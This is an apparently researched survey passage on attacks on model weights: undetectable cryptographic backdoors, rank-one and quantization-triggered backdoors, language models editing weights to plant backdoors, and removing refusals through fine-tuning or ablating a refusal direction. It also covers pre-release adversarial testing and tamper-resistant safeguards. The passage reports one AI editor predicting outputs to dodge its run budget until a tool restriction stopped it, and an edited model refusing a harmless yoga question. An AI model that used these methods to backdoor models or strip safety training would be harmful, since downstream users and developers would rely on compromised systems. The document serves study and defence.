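Training sets only the output weights $w_i$. An honest supplier draws each vector $g_i$ from a bell curve. A dishonest one picks a secret vector $s$ and draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i\cdot s$ is close to a half-integer such as 0.5 or $-2.5$. Adding $s$ to an input shifts each cosine by half a turn, plus some number of whole turns, which reverses its sign. If $g_i\cdot x+b_i$ is 0.1, for example, the cosine is 0.81, and a shift of 2.5 makes it $-0.81$. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the classification flips whatever the output weights are.

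Each $g_i$ looks like an ordinary random vector to anyone who doesn't know $s$. Distinguishing it from one is at least as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, which also underlie cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. If those problems are hard in the worst case, no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar construction for ReLU networks with one hidden layer relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a sparse pattern in high-dimensional data.

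However, this backdoor is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an input before and after activation can subtract one from the other to get $s$, then use it to flip the classification of any input.

### What the theorems leave open

For ordinary trained networks, the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues prove less than their stated conclusion, which is that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first theorem covers any network but does not hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights. The second does, but only when the hidden layer stays random. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second theorem applies to single-layer networks with weights from a known distribution, which gives the tester a definite idea of what an honestly trained network looks like. In an ordinary deep network, gradient descent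 changes every layer, and nobody has an exact description of the weights that honest training would produce.

Goldwasser and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. Their theorems don't imply that backdoors made by poisoning or by the other methods of weight editing are hard to find. The theorems concern a customer who receives only the supplier's version of the network and has no trusted copy to compare it with.

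A customer may be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it by adding random noise to each input several times and averaging the answers, which removes the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise. More noise reduces accuracy further, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger. The customer could also demand a proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. In the second construction, the supplier tampers only with the random numbers, so this defense would fail unless the proof covered them too.

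Fine-tuning is a less reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a supplier can rewrite any network, with one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but every loss has a gradient of zero. Gradient descent then leaves the weights unchanged, and the backdoor stays. But a customer who tried to adapt such a network to a new task would find that it never learned, which is suspicious.

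*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to any training method, provided that the supplier then obfuscates the network. It assumes indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that two programs of equal size that compute the same function look alike. These backdoors withstand inspection and are non-replicable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes such constructions as inefficient and far from practical. The 2024 proof compares a backdoored obfuscated network with an honest obfuscated one, so a customer could avoid the problem by refusing obfuscated networks.

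In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that backdoors installed by poisoning can't have this kind of protection. In a poisoning attack, the model learns the rule that recognises the trigger only from the labels of the training examples. If training installs the rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain the rule too. The attacker can't prevent this by choosing a rule that is too hard to learn, because training wouldn't install it.

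Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using rules that depend on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, which made the rule easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the rule hard to learn, both stayed at chance.

The result assumes that the defender has a representative sample of triggered inputs, and an attacker can make those very rare. It also concerns reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists. Still, it gives a reason to distinguish the two kinds of backdoor. An attacker who writes weights directly, unlike a poisoner, can in principle hide a rule that nobody could learn from examples, as in the signature construction. By Kaneko's definition, the attack of Garg and colleagues probably counts as poisoning because the trigger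 rule comes from labelled examples, even though the attacker starts from a finished model and runs the training.

### Rank-one edits

Language models have too many neurons for anyone to set by hand in every layer, but a simple formula can change one behaviour of a layer. A layer multiplies its input vector $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$. A rank-one edit adds the product of two vectors to this matrix:

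$$W'=W+uv^{\top}$$

The new output is $W'x=Wx+u\,(v\cdot x)$. The vector $v$ determines which inputs the edit affects and how strongly, and $u$ determines what it adds to their output. To map a chosen input direction $k$ to a new output $y^*$, the attacker picks a $v$ with $v\cdot k=1$ and sets $u=y^*-Wk$. The edit doesn't change the output for inputs at right angles to $v$.

Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs that passes its input through unchanged. Suppose the trigger produces the vector $k=(1,1)$, ordinary inputs look like $(1,-1)$, and the attacker wants the trigger to give $(1,-3)$. With $v=(0.5,0.5)$ and $u=(0,-4)$, the edited matrix is

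$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

It maps $(1,1)$ to $(1,-3)$ and still maps $(1,-1)$ to itself. But it also changes the output for $(1,0)$ from $(1,0)$ to $(1,-2)$, because that input lies partly along $v$ and receives half of the shift.

To reduce such side effects, the attacker wants $v\cdot x$ to be small for ordinary inputs. If $C$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over ordinary inputs and has an inverse, the choice that minimises the average squared effect is

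$$v=\frac{C^{-1}k}{k^\top C^{-1}k}$$

The attacker therefore needs statistics about ordinary text as well as the weights. A backdoor has an advantage over other edits here because the attacker can choose an unusual trigger whose direction $k$ has little in common with those of ordinary inputs.

Researchers developed rank-one editing for a harmless purpose. ROME (Meng and colleagues, 2022) uses it to change a single fact stored in a language model, such as the city where a landmark stands. BadEdit (Li and colleagues, 2024) treats installing a backdoor as an editing problem, with the trigger in place of the fact's subject and the attacker's chosen response in place of the new fact. This requires no training run, but a person still has to choose the layer, gather the statistics and derive the formula. Liu and colleagues regard this manual work as the main barrier remaining with such methods.

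### Backdoors that appear after quantization

Quantizing a downloaded model changes nearly every weight through rounding, and an attacker who knows the rounding rule can choose the original weights so that these changes activate a backdoor.

Suppose quantization rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of 0.1. A neuron detects a trigger with ten parts, and the attacker gives each part a weight of 0.051. The bias is $-0.75$ and stays at full precision. When the trigger is present, the ten weights add up to 0.51, which is below the threshold of 0.75, so ReLU outputs zero and the backdoor stays inactive. Quantization rounds each 0.051 up to 0.1, so the sum becomes 1.0 and the neuron fires.

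In a real network the attacker can spread the same effect over many neurons. A range of full-precision weights rounds to the same quantized values, so the attacker can choose quantized values that contain a backdoor, then search that range for full-precision weights that make the network behave normally.

Testing the downloaded file doesn't reveal a backdoor that becomes active only after quantization, even with the right trigger, because the file doesn't yet behave maliciously. To detect it, users have to test the quantized version they will run. The attacker has to guess which quantization format users will choose, because a backdoor designed for one format may fail in another.

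### Language models that read and write weights

In November 2026, researchers began to ask whether a language model could do the expert's part of the work. Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, introduced the idea in a blog post on 2 November, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) traces the term "weight-space programming" to this post and defines it as a general-purpose language model reading and writing a network's weights from a description in ordinary language, without gradient descent.

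In their best-known result, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra repaired a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by changing 131,072 of its weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The model's score on the mathematics test MATH-500 rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent. According to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, a Chinese news report, the small model often repeated itself until it ran out of space, and 85 of its first 96 test answers ended that way. Astra had a Python environment, practice problems and up to 50 rounds of running the model. It found a direction in two layers that drove the repetition, and weakened that direction. The same approach barely helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely repeated itself and whose score rose from 6.8 to at most 7.7 per cent. The edit to Qwen therefore seems to have reduced the repetition without adding any mathematical ability.

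Other researchers quickly questioned how much the editor understood. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) warns that an editor that can run the network and try again may succeed through search instead of understanding. The Oxford researcher Fazl Barez suggests in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments in which people did the same thing. *WeightBench* (2026), a test of this skill, found that models could write simple control networks from scratch but lacked the precision to repair networks without damaging them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that models could write a game-playing strategy as code before they could write it as weights.

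An attacker doesn't need the editor to understand the network, only to produce weights that work.

### Five editors without data or feedback

Wang and colleagues gave five language models the weights of a trained network to edit and a written description of a backdoor. The models received no task examples, could not run the target network or compute its gradients, and got no test results back. They could look up public reference material for the target image networks and the vocabulary of the target language model.

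The three targets were a small digit classifier with about 235,000 parameters, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, and Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to sort news articles into four categories. The trigger was a white square in the corner for images and the word "flag" at the end for articles. Wang and colleagues counted success only on inputs from outside the chosen class. All five edits of the digit classifier succeeded on all of these inputs and left its accuracy at 94.99 per cent.

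| Editor | Digit classifier: weights changed | ResNet-18: success | ResNet-18: accuracy | Qwen: success | Qwen: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the edit) | 0 | 1.3% | 92.0% | 0.9% | 94.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 100% | 90.5% | 100% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 913 | 100% | 83.5% | 0.9% | 94.5% |
| Kimi-V3 | 1,052 | 100% | 85.8% | 0.9% | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8,475 | 100% | 69.5% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
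| Tencent Hy4 | 1,179 | 1.3% | 91.6% | 1.0% | 94.8% |

Only Astra succeeded on all three targets. The number of changed weights is a poor guide to the quality of an edit. Astra's successful edit of Qwen changed 119,300 weights, while Hy4 changed 11.3 million without effect. DeepSeek's edit of ResNet-18 changed fewer weights than any other successful edit of that network, but the edited network labelled 24.4 per cent of ordinary images from other classes as aeroplanes, the chosen class, which is closer to a general bias than to a backdoor.

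The digit classifier was an easy target because handwritten digits almost never reach the corner of the image. Weights on those pixels nearly always multiply zero, so changing them rarely affects the output for ordinary digits. This probably explains why accuracy was the same after all five edits. Astra's six changes can't have covered all nine pixels of the square, so part of the square may be enough to trigger the backdoor. The test images contained either the whole square or none of it, so they couldn't confirm this.

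The Qwen result is more impressive, because the editor had to get a signal from one word through many layers without running the model. But the word always came at the end of the article, just before a fixed question, and the model only had to choose among four labels. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a plausible explanation of how an edit could exploit the trigger's fixed position, yet its edit in the main comparison did nothing, so an editor's explanation is poor evidence of what its edit does.

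Wang and colleagues had no complete record of repeated attempts, so their results don't show how often a new request would succeed or how often the editors refuse. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples also had success rates of 100 per cent on Qwen, 99.8 per cent on the digit classifier and 94.6 per cent on ResNet-18. All three datasets are public, so a real attacker could have used them. A language model reduces the expertise that attacker needs, but it doesn't let them attack a target they couldn't attack before.

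### A cheap editor with feedback

Liu and colleagues gave their editor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at low reasoning effort, more information. It received several hundred labelled reviews and could run the target model on a GPU within a budget. It had no gradients, no hint about which layer to change and no editing formula. The targets were Qwen3.5-0.8B, Llama-3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B, and the reviews were either film reviews from IMDb or business reviews from Yelp. The team ran three sessions for each combination of model and dataset, 18 in all.

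The trigger was the symbol § on its own, directly after the word "Sentiment:" at the end of the prompt. It had to turn positive verdicts into negative ones and leave negative ones unchanged. Liu and colleagues also tested five conditions in which the verdict had to stay the same, including a doubled symbol, a symbol followed by a full stop and a symbol inside the review.

All 18 sessions produced a working backdoor. Mean attack success was 99.2 per cent on reviews from the dataset used for editing and 97.6 per cent on reviews from the other dataset. Clean accuracy barely changed, and average scores on general tests stayed within 1.7 points of the original models' scores. On average, a session took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74 in fees for the editor, not counting the cost of the graphics processor.

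Feedback was probably the main reason for this success. A version of the same editor had failed on a smaller Qwen model when Wang and colleagues tested it, although on a different task. In Liu and colleagues' sessions, the editor's first attempts flipped 67 to 90 per cent of triggered reviews but also raised errors on near matches of the trigger by 25 to 55 points. The editor tested an average of 3.8 versions per session and reduced this side effect to less than 4 points on average. During these sessions, 171 of its 436 calculations failed.

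In 17 of the 18 sessions, the editor chose the last block of layers. The early layers process each symbol almost in isolation, so they represent a lone § much like a doubled one. By the last block, the model has combined the symbol with its context, which makes the two easier to tell apart. In one session, the trigger stood out from its near matches by a factor of at most 5 in the first layer and by a factor of 60 in the last.

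The editor usually made a rank-one or similar change. In one session on SmolLM3-3B, it altered 22.47 million of the 22.54 million weights in a matrix but changed the matrix's Frobenius norm (its length as one long vector) by only 0.54 per cent. In a session on Llama-3.2-1B, it rebuilt a single neuron as a trigger detector, much as the handcrafted attacks did. This changed 6,144 weights, or 0.0005 per cent of the model, and the attack succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time on IMDb and 100 per cent on Yelp.

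Some of the damage didn't show up in average accuracy. On one set of reviews, the edited Llama models made more errors on positive reviews and fewer on negative ones, so accuracy barely changed even though about 46 classifications had flipped. Measuring accuracy separately for positive and negative reviews would reveal the shift.

In an early trial where the editor could run ordinary Python code, it sometimes multiplied recorded internal values by saved weights to predict the model's answers without using its budget. Liu and colleagues then replaced Python with a restricted tool that blocks this calculation. Anyone claiming that an editor worked without running the target model has to rule out such workarounds.

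The backdoor would be hard to exploit as it stands. The symbol has to follow "Sentiment:", which is part of the operator's prompt, and by design it has no effect inside a review, so someone who can only write reviews could not trigger the backdoor. Liu and colleagues also didn't test BadEdit or any other human-designed method under the same conditions, so their results show that the editor can replace the expert but don't show that it performs better.

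Both studies attacked small models, with at most 3 billion parameters in Liu and colleagues' study and about 0.5 billion in Wang and colleagues'. Every backdoor in both studies changed a model's choice among fixed labels. Lazarus, an attack developed around the same time by Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft Research and other institutions, goes further. According to Wang and colleagues, it reprograms a few dormant neurons so that a trigger makes a language-model agent take malicious actions. A coding agent helped discover the idea, but the attack uses a specialised editing procedure.

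Both studies also gave the editor the weights at the start. An attacker who pays $1.74 for an edit still has to get the altered file to victims. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that users check signed records of a model's origin and not rely on benchmark scores alone.

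## Removing safety training by changing weights, from 2023

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, but this safety training exists only in the weights. Someone who wants to remove it can alter a private copy of the model and use it themselves, whereas an attacker who plants a backdoor has to get the altered file to victims. Starting in 2023, researchers measured how little work it takes to undo safety training.

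### What the attacker gains from a public file

A chatbot's customers can only search for a prompt that gets past its refusals, while the provider watches for misuse, screens the answers and updates the model. These safeguards don't protect an open-weight model. An attacker with the weights can try thousands of changes, keep the one that works best and run the altered model where nobody is watching. If the developer finds a weakness after release, a corrected version doesn't fix the copies people have already downloaded.

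A customer who fine-tunes a model through a provider's service has more power than someone who can only query it, because the customer's examples change the weights, but less than someone who can download the weights, because the provider still controls the training. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that defences applied during or after fine-tuning only work if the defender controls the fine-tuning. A developer who releases weights publicly therefore has to build any lasting safeguard into them before release.

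### Ten examples and twenty cents

The best-known early measurements come from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat on their own machines. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of passes through the data. They gave each model 330 harmful requests in 11 categories taken from the two companies' usage policies. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harm, and the harmful-response rate is the share of answers that scored 5.

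They used three kinds of data. The first paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The second contained nothing harmful but trained the model to take on the identity of an assistant that always obeys. The third was ordinary instruction-following datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, which a customer with no bad intentions might use.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | After | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before | After |
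|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 obedient-identity examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The obedient-identity figures are the highest obtained across several lengths of training.

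The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2, although safety training had used thousands or millions of examples. Ten examples are too few to teach a model much about a dangerous subject, but they can stop it from refusing, and it then answers from what it already knew. Qi and colleagues concluded that safety training makes only fairly superficial changes to a model.

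Training on harmless data weakens safety less than training on harmful data, but it is harder to guard against because the customer isn't looking for the problem. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget its safety training, or that learning to be more helpful conflicts with learning to refuse. As with backdoors, the damage depends on how far the gradient of the new task conflicts with that of the behaviour already in the weights. If every example shows the model complying, the gradients can conflict even though no example is harmful, and each training step then weakens the refusals a little. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected.

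Qi and colleagues also tested defences a provider could use. OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged 17 of 100 harmful training requests, and the fine-tuning service's own screening stopped none. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but no screening tool flagged the obedient-identity examples. Mixing 100 safety examples with the 100 harmful ones reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate from 91.8 to 23.0 per cent, still far above the original 1.8. Testing the finished model could also miss harmful behaviour, since a model the researchers trained with a backdoor gave harmful answers to 4.2 per cent of plain requests but 63.3 per cent of requests that contained the trigger.

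Newer models have long since replaced both of these, and Qi and colleagues reported their results to OpenAI before publishing, so the GPT-3.5 figures don't show what a provider's service allows now. Later studies found that safety training can still be removed from open-weight models. In 2025 OpenAI researchers reduced the refusals of the company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b to nearly zero without lowering its scores on general tests. In 2026 Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion parameters and found at least one highly effective attack on each, with little loss of capability.

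### A direction for refusal

Fine-tuning shows that refusals are easy to remove, but not why. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) offered an explanation that also led to a simpler attack.

A language model keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, for each word or word fragment in its input, and each layer updates these numbers by adding to them. Unlike weights, activations depend on the input. Arditi and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones, then scaled the resulting vector to length 1 to get a direction $\hat r$.

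They tested whether this direction controls refusal by changing activations while the model ran. To remove it, they subtracted from each activation $x$ the part that lies along $\hat r$:

$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot x)$$

The models then answered many harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding the vector instead made them refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both effects appeared in all 13 chat models tested, which came from five families and had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters.

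The same subtraction can be made permanent. A layer adds its output to the activations through a matrix of weights $W$, and replacing that matrix with

$$W'=W-\hat r\,\hat r^{\top}W$$

removes the part of its output that lies along $\hat r$. If nothing in the model writes along $\hat r$, the total has no component in that direction either. Suppose $\hat r=(0.6,0.8)$ and a layer would have added $(3,1)$. The part along $\hat r$ has length $0.6\times3+0.8\times1=2.6$, so the edited layer adds $(3,1)-2.6\times(0.6,0.8)=(1.44,-1.08)$, which is at right angles to $\hat r$.

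This is a rank-one edit with $u=-\hat r$ and $v=W^\top\hat r$. Unlike a backdoor, it removes one kind of signal for every input. It requires no training run or examples of harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues estimate that it costs less than $5 in computing time for a model with 70 billion parameters.

They measured success on 159 harmful requests from a standard test called HarmBench. The last column gives the results of GCG, an input attack that optimises a separate string of text for each request.

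| Model | No attack | Edited weights, default system prompt | Edited weights, no system prompt | GCG, default system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |

The edit often failed when Llama-2's default system prompt, which includes an instruction to be safe, was in place. Anyone who holds the weights can leave the prompt out, so the higher figures measured without it matter more for open release. Most scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within the margin of error. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family, possibly because its questions about conspiracies and stereotypes are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

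Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, repeated this kind of edit on the newer Llama-3.1-8B. On three sets of harmful requests, attack success rose from 5–13 per cent to 85–97 per cent. They counted a request as answered if any of 96 differently edited versions of the model answered it, so any single version may have done worse, but an attacker with the public model file can make all 96. A later attack, PrisonBreak, suppresses refusal by flipping bits in the weights, without training or matrix algebra.

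### Is it really one direction?

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof and said they didn't know what the direction represents. It might represent harm or danger, and refusal only indirectly. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, Zhao and colleagues found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in 2025. They also found that some prompts stopped a model from refusing even though it still represented the request as harmful internally.

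*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) challenges the idea that a single direction controls refusal. It reports cones of up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. Each cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative coefficients, and directions sampled from inside the cones also controlled refusal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, including refusals of harmful requests, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. Each kind had its own direction, and these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. If two directions have a similarity of 0.5, removing one leaves $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 87 per cent, of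 the length of the other. This may be why directions found from one kind of refusal transferred poorly. In Gemma 2, none of them removed more than 14.1 per cent of refusals on a mixed test. A direction computed from all 11 kinds together removed 81.1 per cent in Gemma 2, and 87.1 and 69.5 per cent in the other two models.

Adding any of the 11 directions made the models refuse almost all requests, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal. Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus other features specific to one subject or style.

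The phrase "a single direction" is therefore too simple a description of how models refuse, but it still fairly describes the attack, because removing one well-chosen direction prevents most refusals. If several directions work, the developer's task is harder, because an attacker can use any direction left unprotected.

### Attacking a model before releasing it

Refusal rates for the released version of an open-weight model are a poor measure of what people can do with it. Developers can learn more by attacking the model themselves before releasing it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues did this with gpt-oss-120b at OpenAI and reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

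They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. Playing this role, they trained the model with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. They rewarded one version for complying with unsafe requests, which produced the near-zero refusal rate. They trained two others to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and one in cybersecurity, with 264 practice challenges.

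The baseline was OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below the "High" level of its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On four internal biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one and lower on the other three. On external tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

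Training for cybersecurity achieved little because the original model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it planned poorly and used tools clumsily. Every model scored zero on the simulated networks unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts on a private copy of a program, but probably not on someone else's live system without being noticed.

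OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level in either field. It also reports that another open-weight model already scored the same as or close to gpt-oss on most of the biology tests.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. On the other hand, their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. OpenAI was judging its own product, although SecureBio took part in some of the testing. Even so, fine-tuning a model before testing it is much more informative than counting its refusals. On one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused every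 question, but after fine-tuning it beat the human experts' score.

### Using weight attacks to estimate what prompts could do

Weight attacks can also help test closed models, whose users can only send prompts. Nobody can try every prompt, so failing to find harmful answers doesn't prove that none exist. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether changing a model's weights or activations would give a more cautious estimate of how harmful its answers could be.

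The researchers made 64 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct using eight methods of unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, here biology with dangerous uses. A published model brought the total to 65. They tested each one with five input attacks and six kinds of tampering, then measured its score on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent. The table shows the original model and the best version from three of the methods.

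| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Random misdirection | 26% | 34% | 57% |

Representation rerouting seemed to have erased the knowledge when models were tested only with prompts. But a few steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of it, so the training had mostly hidden it. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied an input attack it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models.

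Logic alone guarantees a bound only in a case that nobody can test. Let $H$ measure how harmful an answer is, $\delta$ a change to the prompt and $\Delta$ a change to the weights. Then

$$\max_{\Delta,\,\delta}H\big(f(x+\delta;\theta+\Delta)\big)\;\ge\;\max_{\delta}H\big(f(x+\delta;\theta)\big)$$

because leaving the weights alone, $\Delta=0$, is one of the options on the left. But an evaluator can't compute either maximum. In practice they find one weight change by training and try it with ordinary prompts, and nothing guarantees that this beats the best prompt for the unaltered model.

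A weight attack doesn't always give an upper estimate of what input attacks can achieve. The best input attack on the original Llama-3 scored 75 per cent, while the best tampering attack scored 71. GCG, an input attack, also beat the refusal edit on both Llama-2 models in the table above when the system prompt was in place. Fine-tuning can stop too early or damage the model's abilities, and a prompt can supply information that the weights don't contain. A weight attack is most likely to give an upper estimate when the model already has the ability and training has only suppressed it, when fine-tuning leaves its other skills intact, and when the evaluator tries several attacks and keeps the best.

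The 64 out of 65 result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because all the models descend from one 8-billion-parameter model and most are successive snapshots of the same eight training runs. The method can also greatly overestimate what customers could extract with the prompts tested when a provider keeps the weights secret. For representation rerouting, tampering added 40 points and the best prompt added only 2. The method is more useful when tampering fails, because a model that stays safe after strong and varied weight attacks will probably resist prompt attacks too.

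Wallace and colleagues used this kind of reasoning when they compared gpt-oss with o3. In biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from the public service by evading its safeguards or splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

### Whether to publish the weights

Supporters of open release can point to clear benefits. Kuo and colleagues list adapting a model to one's own needs, running it privately and doing open research. Safety research also depends on public weights. Arditi and colleagues could not have found the refusal direction just by typing prompts into a chatbot, and Che and colleagues published their 64 models so that others could study why unlearning fails.

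The other main argument for release concerns marginal risk, the harm a model makes possible beyond what people could already do. If a similar model is already public, withholding a new one gives up its benefits without protecting anyone. Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight for gpt-oss than OpenAI had in earlier releases, and their results contributed to the decision to release the model. Arditi and colleagues make a similar case for publishing their attack, since people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

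Opponents of open release can reply that a company can't withdraw an open model once it is released, whereas it can restrict a closed model the day after discovering a misjudgment. Tests before release also measure only what attackers can do with the methods of that time, and later attackers will have better methods and cheaper computing to use on the same weights.

Looking only at marginal risk also lets danger build up gradually. If each of five new models scores 3 points higher than the best open model before it, no single release seems to matter much, but the last scores 15 points above the starting level. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. They expect that even small open models could reach the High level if progress continues at a similar pace. Hossain and colleagues estimate that the best open models are only several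 months behind the best closed ones, and developers of those closed models have warned that the models may be crossing dangerous thresholds.

Both sides can accept that refusals offer little protection once the weights are public. The decision to release a model should therefore depend on what it can do without refusals. The case for releasing gpt-oss was reasonable, because even the fine-tuned versions stayed below the High level and comparable models were already available. The same argument would not justify releasing a model that crosses that level once someone removes its refusals. A developer who wanted to release such a model would have to keep the dangerous knowledge out of it or find a safeguard that survives fine-tuning.

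## Making safeguards survive weight changes, from 2024

Ordinary refusals disappear after a few steps of fine-tuning, so from 2024 several groups tried to build safeguards into the weights that would survive fine-tuning.

### What a lasting safeguard has to do

Let $H$ measure a model's harmful ability and $C$ its ordinary ability. Let $\mathcal A$ contain every attack that fits a stated budget of data, training steps and computing. The developer looks for weights $\theta$ with

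$$C(\theta)\ge c\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_{A\in\mathcal A}H\big(A(\theta)\big)\le h$$

where $A(\theta)$ is the model after the attack, and the developer chooses the limits $c$ and $h$. The condition on $C$ is necessary because anyone can make a model safe by overwriting its weights with noise. The budget needs a ceiling too. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, assume that the attacker won't spend a significant fraction of the original training cost, since someone with that much money could train a model without safeguards.

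Some defences let the attacker raise $H$ but try to make $C$ collapse at the same time, so that the altered model agrees to help but no longer can. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, call this approach "self-destruction" and call defences that try to keep $H$ low "anchoring".

Either way, the developer must commit to one set of weights before the attacker acts. The attacker can then read those weights, choose the data, learning rate and number of steps, and start again from the original file after every failure. If the developer prepares for a longer attack, the attacker can train for longer still. Zloczower and colleagues recall a warning from research on input attacks, that few realistic attackers can run 100 steps of optimisation but not 1,000. A certified bound would prove that a safeguard holds, but only for weight changes of limited size, and fine-tuning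 has no such limit.

A limited safeguard can still be useful if its developer states the limits. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare this to certifying a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but it doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts.

### Rehearsing the attack during training

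Tamirisa and colleagues' method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), prepares a model for tampering by attacking it repeatedly during training. It starts from a model with a simpler safeguard, which pushes the activations for dangerous text towards random vectors. On multiple-choice biosecurity questions, where guessing gives 25 per cent, this safeguard alone lowered accuracy from 70.5 to 27.3 per cent, but fine-tuning attacks raised it back to 61.6 per cent on average.

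TAR then runs two nested loops. The inner loop plays the attacker, taking 64 fine-tuning steps on the current weights. The outer loop measures the attacked model and changes the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It repeats this 750 times, minimising

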